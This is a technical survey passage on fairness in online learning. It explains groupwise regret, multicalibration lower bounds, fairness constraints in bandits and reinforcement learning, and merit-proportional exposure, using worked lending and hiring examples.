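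No algorithm in this model can guarantee regret below the order of T(g)^(2/3), even for disjoint groups, because it must balance the loss it incurs by observing outcomes against the errors it makes without them. Real one-sided feedback is easier to learn from, since a lender that approves someone who repays sees the outcome without making a mistake. For a single population, *Apple Tasting* proves a bound of order √(T log T) that also covers many infinite classes of rules. Blum and Lykouris leave open whether finer use of this feedback would improve the guarantees for overlapping groups.

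### Too many rules, then too many groups

Keeping one expert for every pair of a rule and a group is feasible only if there are few rules, and linear regression has infinitely many. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, therefore run one learning algorithm per group and use AdaNormalHedge to choose among those whose group includes the current person. Each group's algorithm learns from every member of its group, even when the learner followed another algorithm's advice. Its regret against the group's best rule is at most some α(g), and the learner's regret against that algorithm is of order √(T(g) log n), so the learner's regret for the group is at most the sum of the two.

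They tested the method on linear regression with squared loss. The baseline was a single regression on all the data, which could also use group membership as a feature. In the synthetic data, each person had one of three shapes and one of two colours, and their outcome was the average of a linear model for their shape and another for their colour.

| Data and group | People | Loss of best linear model | Baseline's regret | Regret of the new method |
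|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, everyone | 100,000 | 89.18 | 0.76 | −39.93 |
| Synthetic, circles | 49,857 | 23.57 | 15.25 | 0.73 |
| Medical costs, smokers | 274 | 0.90 | 5.06 | 1.47 |
| Medical costs, non-smokers | 1,064 | 5.57 | 1.70 | 0.73 |
| Adult income, Black | 4,694 | 94.58 | 6.16 | 2.79 |
| Adult income, "Other" race | 406 | 7.50 | 3.28 | 3.21 |

On the synthetic data, the baseline had almost no regret overall but a large regret for circles, so low overall regret is weak evidence of low regret for any one group. The new method's regret is sometimes negative because it combines linear models and can outperform any single one. Arrival order also mattered. When every red individual came before every green one, the baseline's regret was 0.61 for red and 24.10 for green, while the new method's was negative for both.

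The results on the Adult data don't support Acharya and colleagues' description of the improvements as substantial across all groups. For the two smallest racial groups, the change was smaller than the variation between random orderings of the data. Acharya and colleagues suggest that gains were modest on Adult because similar models fit all the groups. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker for small groups, since a regret of order √T(g) is a larger share of a small group's total. On medical costs, the method helped most among smokers, but its loss for them was still about 2.6 times that of the best linear model.

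This method still has to list every group, and combinations of attributes can produce too many to list. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, avoid the list by assuming an optimization oracle, a subroutine that searches past data for the best pair of a group and a rule. Such an oracle cannot make learning efficient against every adversary. According to Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, earlier work showed that vanishing regret can require running time of about the square root of the number of experts. The limit is computational, since sleeping experts achieve low regret when running time is ignored. Deng and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary, which can choose outcomes freely but must draw each person from a distribution that is not too concentrated. Their algorithm's regret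 is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

That result requires many extra draws from a known reference distribution. For independent data without such draws, their regret is of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. Okoroafor reduces this to about √T, or 1,000, using only the data already seen. Okoroafor also proves that finding the best pair of group and rule can be intractable even when finding the best group and finding the best rule are each easy. For independent data, the learner can avoid this problem by searching over rules alone, provided each person belongs to a limited number of groups and the learner can list them. With five attributes, for example, a person belongs to at most 32 groups defined by combinations of attribute values, however many groups exist.

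## Calibrated forecasts for many groups at once

A learner can match the best available rule for every group and still issue misleading probabilities. If every rule overstates the chance that young applicants repay, a learner with low regret may overstate it too. Calibration is a standard that doesn't depend on the available rules. It requires that, of the people with a forecast of 70%, 70% repay. Multicalibration requires this within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Because the learner sees each applicant's features, and any group memberships that depend on them, before it forecasts, it can meet this requirement on any sequence. For some lists of groups, however, it provably needs more data than ordinary calibration does.

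### Measuring the error

Let pₜ be the forecast in round t, and let yₜ be 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. The cumulative calibration error adds up the mismatch at each forecast value v:

Err = Σ over v of | Σ (v − yₜ), summed over rounds with pₜ = v |

For a group g, write g(xₜ, pₜ) = 1 if the applicant belongs to it and 0 if not, where xₜ stands for the applicant's features. The group's error counts only its members:

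Err(g) = Σ over v of | Σ g(xₜ, pₜ)(v − yₜ), summed over rounds with pₜ = v |

The multicalibration error is the largest Err(g) on the list. Suppose a lender uses only two forecasts:

| Forecast | Group | Applicants | Repayers expected | Repayers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | 500 | 100 | 150 |
| 20% | B | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| 60% | A | 500 | 300 | 270 |
| 60% | B | 500 | 300 | 330 |

Among all applicants, exactly 20% of those given a 20% forecast repay, as do exactly 60% of those given a 60% forecast, so the ordinary calibration error is zero. Group A's error is 50 + 30 = 80, and so is B's, which makes the multicalibration error 80. Mismatches at different forecasts are added and do not cancel. The lender expected 400 repayers from A and got 420, a difference of only 20, because it underrated one half of A and overrated the other.

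With two disjoint groups, the lender could recalibrate each one separately. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) points out that this fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list. Its example is a hospital risk score, with groups such as older patients, patients of one clinic, and every group that a small decision tree can pick out.

### Calibration on any sequence

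A deterministic learner fails here, as it does with regret, because the adversary can predict each forecast. The adversary lets applicants repay only when the forecast is below 50%, which makes the error at least T/2.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that randomizing solves the problem. Their learner keeps the expected error at order T^(2/3) against any adversary that cannot see the current random draw. *Calibeating* (2022) traces the simplest proof to an argument Sergiu Hart gave in 1995. Hart's argument uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that a suitable learner exists, without constructing one.

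Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in its modern form in 2018. Lehrer had already published an online algorithm for similar requirements in 2001, and Sandroni and colleagues published another in 2003, according to *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Gupta and colleagues gave the first efficient online algorithm whose error grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

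### Where T^(2/3) comes from

Hart's argument starts with a learner that knows each applicant's chance of repaying. Announcing the exact chance every time would not be enough to keep the calibration error small. If all the chances differ slightly, the learner uses each forecast only once, so the differences between forecasts and outcomes don't cancel, and the error grows in proportion to T.

The learner can instead round to one of m evenly spaced values. Rounding shifts each forecast by at most 1/m, which adds at most T/m in total. Chance adds a second error. If the learner uses a value k times, the number of repayers typically differs from its expectation by about √k. With m values used T/m times each, this comes to m√(T/m) = √(mT). For a million applicants:

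| Forecast values m | Error from rounding, T/m | Error from chance, √(mT) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

The two errors balance at m = T^(1/3), where each equals T^(2/3). By the minimax theorem, a learner that doesn't know the chances can do equally well.

Both estimates also hold on any subset of the rounds, so the same argument covers many groups at once. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) and *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025) independently give algorithms with multicalibration error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

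### A shortcut for ordinary calibration

A learner can lower its ordinary calibration error by misreporting. Suppose too many applicants with a forecast of 50% have repaid so far. When an applicant with a 45% chance arrives, the lender can forecast 50%, which shrinks the surplus by 0.05 on average. The forecast is wrong for this applicant, but the error depends only on the total surplus or shortfall at each forecast value.

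In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) study this shortcut through a game on a row of n cells, which stand for forecast values. In each round, one player points at an empty cell and the other puts a plus or a minus there. A plus represents a surplus of repayers, and a minus represents a shortage. An applicant with a lower chance of repaying can help cancel a surplus, so the second player may erase any plus to the right of the chosen cell, and likewise any minus to its left. Dagan and colleagues prove that the second player can keep the number of signs left after n rounds to order n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0, which gives a calibration error of order T^(2/3−ε/18).

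Their proof gives no value for ε. Dai and Fishelson obtained the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026). Neither proof provides an efficient algorithm, but Zhang found one with an exponent below 2/3 in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026). Dagan and colleagues show that an oblivious adversary can force an error of order T^0.54389. The best exponent for ordinary calibration therefore lies between 0.544 and 0.663.

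### Three groups that block the shortcut

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina et al., 2026) proves that no such shortcut can improve on the T^(2/3) error rate for multicalibration in general. The proof uses a mild, oblivious adversary. Applicants' chances of repaying cycle through about m/2 evenly spaced values between 25% and 75%, with m close to T^(1/3). Outcomes are independent, and the features reveal each applicant's chance exactly.

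Each applicant belongs to exactly one of the three groups, depending on how the forecast compares with the true chance. The first contains applicants whose forecast is too high by at least a small margin η, the second those whose forecast is too low by at least η, and the third everyone else.

With a million applicants, there are 51 possible chances, from 25% to 75% in steps of one percentage point. If η is a tenth of a point, three simple strategies have roughly these expected errors:

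| Forecast | Ordinary calibration | Too high | Too low | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 380 | 63,700 | 63,700 | 60 |
| Midpoint of two neighbouring chances | 1,900 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 50 |
| The true chance | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 2,700 |

Forecasting 50% for everyone has the best ordinary calibration of these, because half the applicants repay and the overestimates cancel the underestimates. Grouping applicants by whether their forecasts are too high or too low prevents this cancellation.

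The proof extends the dilemma to every learner. Each forecast that is too high by at least η adds at least η to the expected total in the first group, and nothing in that group offsets it. Forecasts that are too low by at least η have the same effect in the second group. If a quarter of all forecasts are off by at least η, one of the two groups therefore has an expected error of at least ηT/8. Since η is proportional to √(m/T), this is of order √(mT), or T^(2/3).

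Suppose instead that fewer than a quarter of the forecasts miss. Then, for chances that together cover at least half of the applicants, at least half of the forecasts are expected to be about right. The learner chooses which ones, and it could stop forecasting correctly after a lucky run. But it must commit to each forecast before seeing the outcome, so each forecast in the third group adds at least 3/16 to the expected square of the running total, whatever happened before. A bound on the fourth power shows that this growth does not come only from a few rare runs with very large totals. The typical total at each of these chances is therefore of order √(T/m).

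The learner cannot use luck among 50% applicants to offset luck among 51% applicants either, because no forecast is within η of both 50% and 51%. Summing the effects of luck over the chances again gives √(mT). Because η is small enough, the learner's small remaining mistakes can cancel at most half of this total.

### Groups that depend only on features

In its original form, multicalibration uses groups that depend only on features. If the number of groups k stays fixed as T grows, there is no separation from ordinary calibration, because the learner can achieve the same exponent of T in the error. The k groups produce at most 2^k combinations of memberships, and the learner can run a separate copy of an ordinary calibration algorithm for each. If one copy has error R(n) after n rounds, all of them together have error at most 2^k · R(T/2^k).

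This does not work for groups that depend on the forecast, because the learner would have to know the forecast before choosing which copy should make it. It is also impractical with many groups, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Sleeping experts avoid this growth when the goal is low regret, but Collina and colleagues show that a similar approach fails for calibration. With about log T groups, a learner that only mixes the forecasts of ordinary calibration algorithms can have almost linear error unless it runs exponentially many copies.

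The paper's second theorem shows that about log³ T groups based on features are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The groups come from Walsh patterns, which split the list of possible chances in half in different ways. With eight chances, one pattern separates the lower four from the upper four, another alternates in pairs, and another one by one. The applicants in each half form a group, and all applicants together form one more.

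These groups can be used to detect a forecast that is too high only indirectly, through a weighted sum of the patterns. For any forecast v, such a sum reproduces the split between true probabilities below v and those above it, and its weights add up to only about log m. A learner whose forecasts are often far from the true probabilities therefore has a large error in at least one group. A learner that stays close to them must spread its forecasts over many values, and randomness in the outcomes produces an error at each value. The learner can use the running totals of these errors to choose its next forecast, but when the total at some value is zero, either outcome there moves it away from zero. Choosing forecasts this way reduces the random error by at most a logarithmic factor.

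The logarithms matter in practice. If we ignore constants, the proven bound of T^(2/3)/log² T is only about 50 for a million applicants, while the bound for ordinary calibration, which also applies here, is about 1,800. The new bound exceeds the ordinary one only after some 10^30 applicants. Collina and colleagues leave open what happens when the number of groups grows with T but more slowly than log³ T.

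### How many more applicants it takes

For a million applicants, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the cumulative errors compare as follows:

| Requirement | Achievable | Unavoidable in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, independent draws | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary calibration, any sequence | 9,500 | 1,800 |
| Multicalibration, any sequence | 10,000 | 10,000 |

An error of 10,000 over a million applicants averages one percentage point per applicant, and this average goes to zero as T grows. Multicalibration is therefore attainable, but it takes longer than ordinary calibration. A learner needs on the order of a million applicants to bring the average down to one point for multicalibration, and somewhere between 24,000 and 860,000 for ordinary calibration. The proven gap is small because the best known guarantee for ordinary calibration is barely better than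 T^(2/3), but the true gap may be much larger.

Multicalibration also needs more examples than ordinary calibration in batch learning, where the dataset is fixed. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), Collina and colleagues prove that a batch learner needs about 1/ε³ examples for an average multicalibration error of ε, and about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. An error of one percentage point therefore takes about a million examples for multicalibration and 10,000 for ordinary calibration. The multicalibration result again requires the number of groups to grow as ε shrinks, though only as a power of log(1/ε). Learning online therefore makes ordinary calibration harder but leaves the exponent for multicalibration unchanged.

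Real data may also be easier to forecast than the worst case. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with a single forecast value and adds finer ones only where it has already made many forecasts. On stable data it uses few values, so chance causes less error. Without groups, if the repayment rate changes at most J − 1 times, the error is of order √(JT), up to logarithmic factors. For a slump followed by a recovery, J = 2, so √(JT) is about 1,400 for a million applicants. With groups, the error depends on how well simple scores built from those groups predict repayment.

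The error formula is also open to criticism. In the three-group construction, a learner that forecasts every applicant's true chance of repaying still has an error of about 2,700. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, describe how tiny changes in the forecasts can also greatly increase the error. If half of 1,000 applicants repay, forecasting 50% for all of them gives an error of zero. Changing each forecast by a different, tiny amount raises the error to about 500, because no two applicants share a forecast any more. Smooth calibration avoids this by treating nearby forecasts almost alike. Ji and Gu prove that the best possible error under this measure is of order √T, but their result does not cover groups.

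### Are these groups worth protecting?

The three groups in the first theorem are hard to see as social groups. Nobody belongs to "applicants whose forecast is too high" before the lender makes the forecast, and two identical applicants can end up in different groups. But people whom a lender underrates share a grievance, and a regulator might reasonably ask whether there are many of them.

Noarov and colleagues allow groups that depend on the forecast because they want forecasts to be reliable for whoever uses them to make decisions. A bank, for example, might want calibrated forecasts among the women it rejects. This group adds no difficulty. If the bank rejects everyone with a forecast below 50%, the error for rejected women is the part of the error for all women that comes from forecasts below 50%, so it can never be larger. The three groups are harder because their boundaries shift with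 the forecast. For example, a forecast of 50% is too high for an applicant with a 45% chance and about right for one with a 50% chance.

The groups in the second theorem depend only on features, but they are no more natural than those in the first. One of them consists of every other value on a list of repayment chances. Neither theorem shows that groups defined by sex, age or city force the slower rate. The argument with separate copies shows that a handful of such groups don't force it. That argument gives no useful guarantee for thousands of combinations of attributes, and it is unclear whether the combinations people care about are as hard as the groups in the proof.

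Long lists of groups can also make a predictor hard for a regulator to check. Okoroafor proves that even approximating the multicalibration error of someone else's predictor can be computationally intractable, including when it is easy to find the best-fitting group for weighted data. For some collections of groups, training a multicalibrated predictor is easier than checking one. A stricter version of multicalibration, which allows a different group for each forecast value, is easier to audit because the regulator can search for the worst group at each value separately.

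## Never favouring a worse candidate before knowing who is better

Error rates and calibration are averages over many rounds, so a learner can offset an early mistake with later decisions. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies a rule that must hold in every decision, which rules out such offsetting. A lender that follows it never gives one applicant a better chance of a loan than a more creditworthy rival. Once the lender knows who is more creditworthy, the rule does not worsen its decisions. Until then, it slows learning, mildly in some problems and exponentially in others.

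### A rule that the best policy already satisfies

Suppose the lender can make only one loan per round and chooses among k applicants, one from each of k groups. This is a bandit problem in which each group is an arm, and the lender learns only whether the chosen applicant repays. In the simplest version, applicants from the same group look identical, and an applicant from group i repays with an unknown probability μᵢ.

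Let πᵢ be the probability with which the lender picks group i in a given round, given its records so far. The lender is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of groups:

πᵢ > πⱼ only if μᵢ > μⱼ

The guarantee has to hold whatever the true repayment probabilities are. It implies that equally creditworthy groups always get equal chances of a loan, but not demographic parity, since a less creditworthy group may get fewer loans or none. Fairness by a similarity metric requires someone to specify who is alike, whereas here expected repayment determines this, and the lender has to learn it.

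A lender that knew every μᵢ could be both fair and optimal by always picking the best group. Without that knowledge, it could stay fair by always holding an equal lottery among all k groups, but its regret would be linear. The difficulty is in moving fairly from the lottery to the best group. Standard bandit algorithms such as UCB (upper confidence bound) pick the arm with the highest plausible reward, so they often favour an arm because its reward is uncertain. This breaks the rule whenever that arm is no better than the others.

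Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule never obliges the learner to favour the better candidate. A lender could favour group A whenever A's applicant is better, hold a lottery whenever B's applicant is better, and still comply. This makes the rule a weak protection but strengthens the negative results, because even such a minimal requirement substantially hurts the learner's performance. In its simplest version, the rule also judges people by their group's average, so a reliable applicant from the second-best group gets no loan once the lender has identified the best group.

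### Chained confidence intervals

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval around each group's repayment rate. Two groups are linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a sequence of links connects them. In each round, the algorithm picks uniformly at random from the group whose interval reaches highest and all groups chained to it. It permanently drops all other groups.

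The example below has three groups whose average repayment rates stay the same as the intervals shrink. The last row uses the paper's formula with δ = 5%.

| | Average | Interval ±0.06 | Interval ±0.05 | Interval ±0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Group B | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Group C | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.61 | dropped |
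| Chances of A, B, C | | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Loans needed per remaining group | | about 3,100 | about 4,700 | about 13,900 |

In the first stage, the intervals of A and C don't overlap, so the lender can be confident that A is better than C. It must still give them equal chances, because B might be exactly as good as A, which would require equal chances for A and B, or exactly as good as C, which would require equal chances for B and C.

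The algorithm is δ-fair because, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true rate in every round. In that case, every group outside the chain is strictly worse than every group inside it, and all groups inside the chain have the same chance of being chosen.

The regret bound follows from the length of the chain. After t rounds, each group still in the lottery has received about t/k loans, so its interval has a width of order √(k/t). A chain can link k such intervals, so the worst group in the lottery may be k√(k/t) below the best one. Adding this up over T rounds gives regret of order √(k³T), up to logarithmic factors. Without the rule, regret of order √(kT) is possible. Average regret therefore starts to fall after about k rounds without the rule and about k³ rounds with it. For ten groups, ignoring constants, that is 10 rounds without the rule and 1,000 with it.

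### Why no fair learner can be faster

Joseph and colleagues prove that every δ-fair learner, not only the one that uses the chain, can incur constant regret per round for about k³ rounds.

Suppose ten groups have repayment rates spaced 0.1 apart. The error in an average of n observations shrinks like 1/√n, so telling two neighbouring groups apart takes about 100 observations of each, which a lottery among all ten takes about 1,000 rounds to collect. An ordinary learner would drop the worst groups long before that because they are far below the best one, but a fair learner must keep them in the lottery while each group is still hard to distinguish from its neighbour. With k groups, the gaps are 1/k, each group needs about k² observations, and the lottery takes about k³ rounds.

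The actual proof draws each group's repayment probability at random from two values:

μᵢ = 1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i + 1)/(3k), each with probability 1/2

With k = 10, group 1 repays at a rate of 36.7% or 40%, group 2 at 40% or 43.3%, and so on up to group 10 at 66.7% or 70%. Neighbouring groups share one possible rate, so they are tied with probability 1/4. Group 10 is always best or tied for best. A lender that knew how the rates were drawn could pick group 10 from the first round and have no regret, but this would be unfair whenever groups 9 and 10 were tied.

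Fairness is defined for fixed repayment rates, so the next step restates it in terms of the lender's data. Bayes' rule gives the probability, given the data, that two neighbours are tied. Suppose that in more than half of all possible histories, the lender treated two neighbours unequally while that probability was above 2δ. The lender would then be unfair with an overall probability above δ, which contradicts δ-fairness. So in at least half of all histories, the lender must continue the lottery among all k groups until the data nearly rule out some tie.

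That requires near-certainty about at least one group. If each of two neighbours still has a probability above √(2δ) of being at their shared value, the probability of a tie is above 2δ. With δ = 1%, the lender must be about 86% sure which of its two possible rates some group has. The two rates are 1/(3k) apart, so telling them apart takes on the order of k² ln(1/δ) observations of that group, and k times as many rounds. For ten groups, that is several hundred observations and several thousand rounds. Throughout the lottery, an average of 53.3% of borrowers repay, compared with 68.3% in group 10, so the lender gets 15 fewer repayments per hundred loans than it would by lending only to group 10.

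Two ways of weakening the rule don't help. The first is to require only that exact equals be treated equally. Joseph and colleagues note that their bounds still apply, since the proof relies only on ties. The second is to exempt ties and forbid only favouring a strictly worse group. This doesn't help because the guarantee has to hold for all repayment rates, and over any fixed number of rounds, data from tied groups look almost the same as data from groups where one is very slightly worse.

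This constraint slows learning, but regret still grows like √T. The extra regret depends on the number of groups and is modest with two or three. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) finds a similar slowdown for a different notion of fairness, which scores the learner by a generalized mean that gives extra weight to low rewards. The best achievable regret per round rises from √(k/T) to √(k^q/T), where q measures how strongly the low rewards count. At q = 3, this matches the dependence on k in Joseph and colleagues' bound.

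### Knowing what one does not know

Usually a lender also sees features xⱼ of the applicant from group j, who repays with probability fⱼ(xⱼ). The functions fⱼ are unknown and may differ between groups, and an adversary may choose the features. The extra regret from requiring fairness now depends on how hard it is to be certain about these functions. Joseph and colleagues make this precise using KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning.

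A KWIK learner receives inputs x one at a time. For each, it either predicts f(x) or outputs "I don't know", and it sees an outcome only after an "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of f(x), and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a bound m(ε, δ). Ordinary online learning, by contrast, allows occasional wrong predictions.

Any KWIK learner can be turned into a fair lender that runs one copy of the learner for each group. If any copy outputs "I don't know", the lender holds a lottery among all k applicants. Otherwise it puts an interval of ±ε around each prediction and applies the chaining rule. A copy gets feedback only if its group wins the lottery, which happens one time in k, so it may need about k·m lotteries before it stops outputting "I don't know". With k copies, the lotteries contribute regret of order k²·m, or k³ up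 to a logarithmic factor if that is larger. Each of the other rounds adds at most 2kε to the regret.

The reverse conversion turns any fair learner into a KWIK learner. The KWIK learner predicts f(x) for an applicant by offering the fair learner a choice between this applicant and an invented rival with a known repayment probability, which it varies from 0 to 100% in steps of, say, ten points. If the fair learner favours the applicant over a 60% rival but favours a 70% rival over the applicant, then f(x) must lie between 60% and 70%, because the learner is fair.

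If the fair learner gives the applicant and the rival equal chances at two or more steps, the procedure outputs "I don't know". It then picks one of two such rivals at random, and the fair learner chooses between that rival and the applicant and learns from the result. The applicant cannot match both rivals, so the fair learner's expected regret in that round is at least a quarter of a step. If the fair learner's total regret is low, the procedure can therefore output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

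Together, the conversions show that fair learning is feasible in about the same problems as KWIK learning. If repayment is a linear function of d features, a known KWIK learner has a bound of order d³/ε⁴. The resulting fair lender has regret of order

T^(4/5) · k^(6/5) · d^(3/5)

up to logarithmic factors and a separate k³ term. This grows more slowly than T, and its dependence on k and d is polynomial. But polynomial costs can still be large, since the bound only becomes informative once T exceeds k⁶d³. With ten features, that is 64,000 rounds for two groups and a billion for ten. These figures describe one algorithm's guarantee, and a better algorithm might need far fewer rounds.

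### An exponential price

The fairness requirement increases regret much more when repayment follows a conjunction, meaning that applicants repay exactly when they have every feature on an unknown list, such as a college degree, a clean driving record and no past default. Without the requirement, a learner can start by assuming, for each group, that all d features are on the list. When someone repays despite lacking some features, the learner removes those features from that group's list. Its total regret is at most of order k²d.

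Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair learner's regret can reach the order of 2^d. They combine the second conversion with an earlier proof that a KWIK learner may have to output "I don't know" for 2^d − 1 applicants in a row.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B. The applicant from A always has all d features and is therefore certain to repay. In B, people repay only if they have all d features, but the lender doesn't know this. B's applicants arrive in order of how many features they have, starting with none, and each combination except the complete one appears once. When the applicant with only a degree and a clean driving record arrives, nobody from B has repaid. This fits a list of all d features, but it also fits a list of just the degree and the driving record, because no earlier applicant had both. If the shorter list is correct, this applicant would repay too, and fairness would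 require equal chances for A and B.

The lender cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to toss a fair coin. The same argument applies to every later applicant. With 20 features, the lender tosses coins for about a million rounds and makes about 524,000 bad loans, while the ordinary learner makes none. The lender knows the list once every combination has appeared, so this is technically another case of slower learning, but with 40 features the delay is about a trillion rounds, longer than any lender could wait.

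The adversary's control over the order matters here. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* assumes instead that features arrive at random, that near-ties are rare, and that each option is clearly best for some share of people. Under these assumptions, the rule increases regret by only a factor of log T for linear rewards.

A rough calculation explains the extra factor of log T. After t rounds, an ordinary learner's estimates are off by about 1/√t. It makes wrong choices only for people whose two best options are that close, about a 1/√t share of everyone, and each wrong choice adds about 1/√t to its regret. Its expected regret in round t is therefore about 1/t, which adds up to about log T over T rounds. A fair learner has to be almost certain before it favours anyone, so it holds a lottery whenever the options are within about √(log T / t) of each other.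 Its expected regret in round t is about (log T)/t, which adds up to about log² T. The lower bound applies to learners that may be unfair with probability only about 1/T. A lender willing to accept a fixed 5% risk of unfairness might have lower regret.

With two options and smooth rewards, an existing algorithm that ignores fairness already satisfies the rule, because proving that one option is worse also proves that the other is best. With three or more, proving that an option isn't the best doesn't establish how it compares with the rest, so dropping it may be unfair.

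### When decisions change what comes next

So far, the lender's decisions have affected what it learns but not who applies next. Jabbari and colleagues extend the rule to reinforcement learning, where each action earns a reward and moves the learner to a new state. In their example, a firm can recruit from a familiar pool of applicants or an unfamiliar one. Recruiting from the unfamiliar pool may lower productivity at first but improve the applicant pool later.

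The learner may not choose one action with higher probability than another unless the first has a higher long-run value. An action's long-run value is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it if the learner behaves optimally afterwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. If the rule compared immediate rewards instead, the learner could never favour an action with a lower immediate reward, even if it led to higher rewards later.

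As before, an optimal policy can satisfy the rule, but learning it may take a very long time. In one example, n states form a row, and the learner can either move forward or return to the first state at each step. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1. If it gives 1, moving forward is better, but if it gives 0.5, both actions are equally good and a fair learner must choose between them by tossing a coin. The learner can't tell which case it is in until it reaches the last state, so it must keep tossing coins until it happens to move forward n − 1 times in a row. With 20 states, this takes about a million steps on average, while a learner that ignored the rule could get there in 19.

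Jabbari and colleagues consider two ways of relaxing the rule by a tolerance α. With k actions, the three versions compare as follows:

| Version | What it forbids | Steps needed to get close to optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any preference for a worse action | At least of order k^n |
| Approximate choice | Giving a worse action a probability more than α higher | At least of order (k/(1 + kα))^n |
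| Approximate action | Any preference for an action whose long-run value is more than α lower | Polynomial in n, but exponential in 1/(1 − γ) |

Allowing slightly unequal probabilities helps only a little. In the chain of 20 states, a tolerance of 0.1 lowers the bound from about a million to about 27,000, but the bound still grows exponentially with the number of states. Allowing the learner to favour slightly worse actions removes this exponential growth, because the learner no longer has to find out which of two nearly equal actions is better. However, a firm that is fair under this definition may favour one group of applicants over a slightly better one.

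Even the version that works is impractical. To estimate long-run values without favouring anyone, the algorithm takes random walks of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and there are exponentially many such walks. For 20 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, its bound exceeds 10²³ steps, even ignoring constants and the effect of the tolerances. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimize the bound, but they prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ).

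Jabbari and colleagues reject the alternative of excusing unfairness during an initial learning period, because learning may last a long time or never end, and the people who arrive during it would suffer from the unfairness. They also worry that exempting even a small fraction of decisions would permit discrimination against an equally small group.

### Shares in proportion to merit

Joseph and colleagues' rule constrains the learner only while it is uncertain which candidate is better. Afterwards, it may choose the best candidate every time, however small that candidate's lead. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) object to this outcome in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, using the example of a website that promotes music albums. If 12% of visitors click on one album and 11% on another, a standard algorithm eventually shows only the first, which may drive a deserving artist out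 of business.

They require each option's share of the exposure to be proportional to its merit:

π\*(a) = f(μₐ) / (sum of f(μ_b) over all options b)

The merit function f turns average reward into merit. If merit equals the click rate, the two albums should get 52% and 48%. A steeper merit function brings the result closer to winner-takes-all, so whoever chooses f decides how much a small lead should matter.

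Maximizing clicks is no longer fair, so the benchmark has to change. Wang and colleagues measure reward regret against the fair policy π\*, and they define fairness regret as the total distance between the learner's shares and the fair ones:

Fairness regret = Σₜ Σₐ |π\*(a) − πₜ(a)|

Their algorithms achieve reward regret of order √(kT), up to logarithms. Their fairness regret has the same bound, multiplied by the steepness of the merit function and divided by the lowest possible merit. The reward regret is much lower than √(k³T) because the learner doesn't have to be exactly fair in every round. Small errors in the estimates cause small errors in the shares, which add up in the fairness regret, whereas under Joseph and colleagues' rule even the slightest preference for a worse candidate is a violation.

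This guarantee requires two conditions. One is that merit stays above a fixed positive minimum. Suppose merit equals average reward, and two options have average rewards of either (0.001, 0.002) or (0.002, 0.002). The fair shares are 1/3 and 2/3 in the first case but 1/2 each in the second. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.7, an average of a million observations is off by about 0.0007. After a million rounds, the learner cannot reliably tell which case it is in, and its fairness regret is at least 0.015 per round in at least one of them.

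The other condition is that merit must not change too steeply with average reward. If merit jumps from 1 to 2 as reward rises from 0 to 0.001, the learner again has to detect a tiny difference in average reward to know whether the fair shares are equal or two to one.

In both proofs, the differences shrink like 1/√T as the horizon T grows, so worst-case fairness regret is linear for every T. If the set of albums is fixed, and merits are positive and vary smoothly with reward, enough data would reveal the fair shares.

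Fair shares are harder to learn when the learner sees only the combined result of several choices. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (Sharma, Jain and Dhamal, 2026) studies this setting, which arises, for example, when a campaign organiser recruits a few users of a social network and sees only their total influence. The paper defines a user's merit as the average amount the user adds to small teams, an adaptation of the Shapley value from game theory. It proves that fairness regret in this setting is at least of order T^(2/3) instead of √T.

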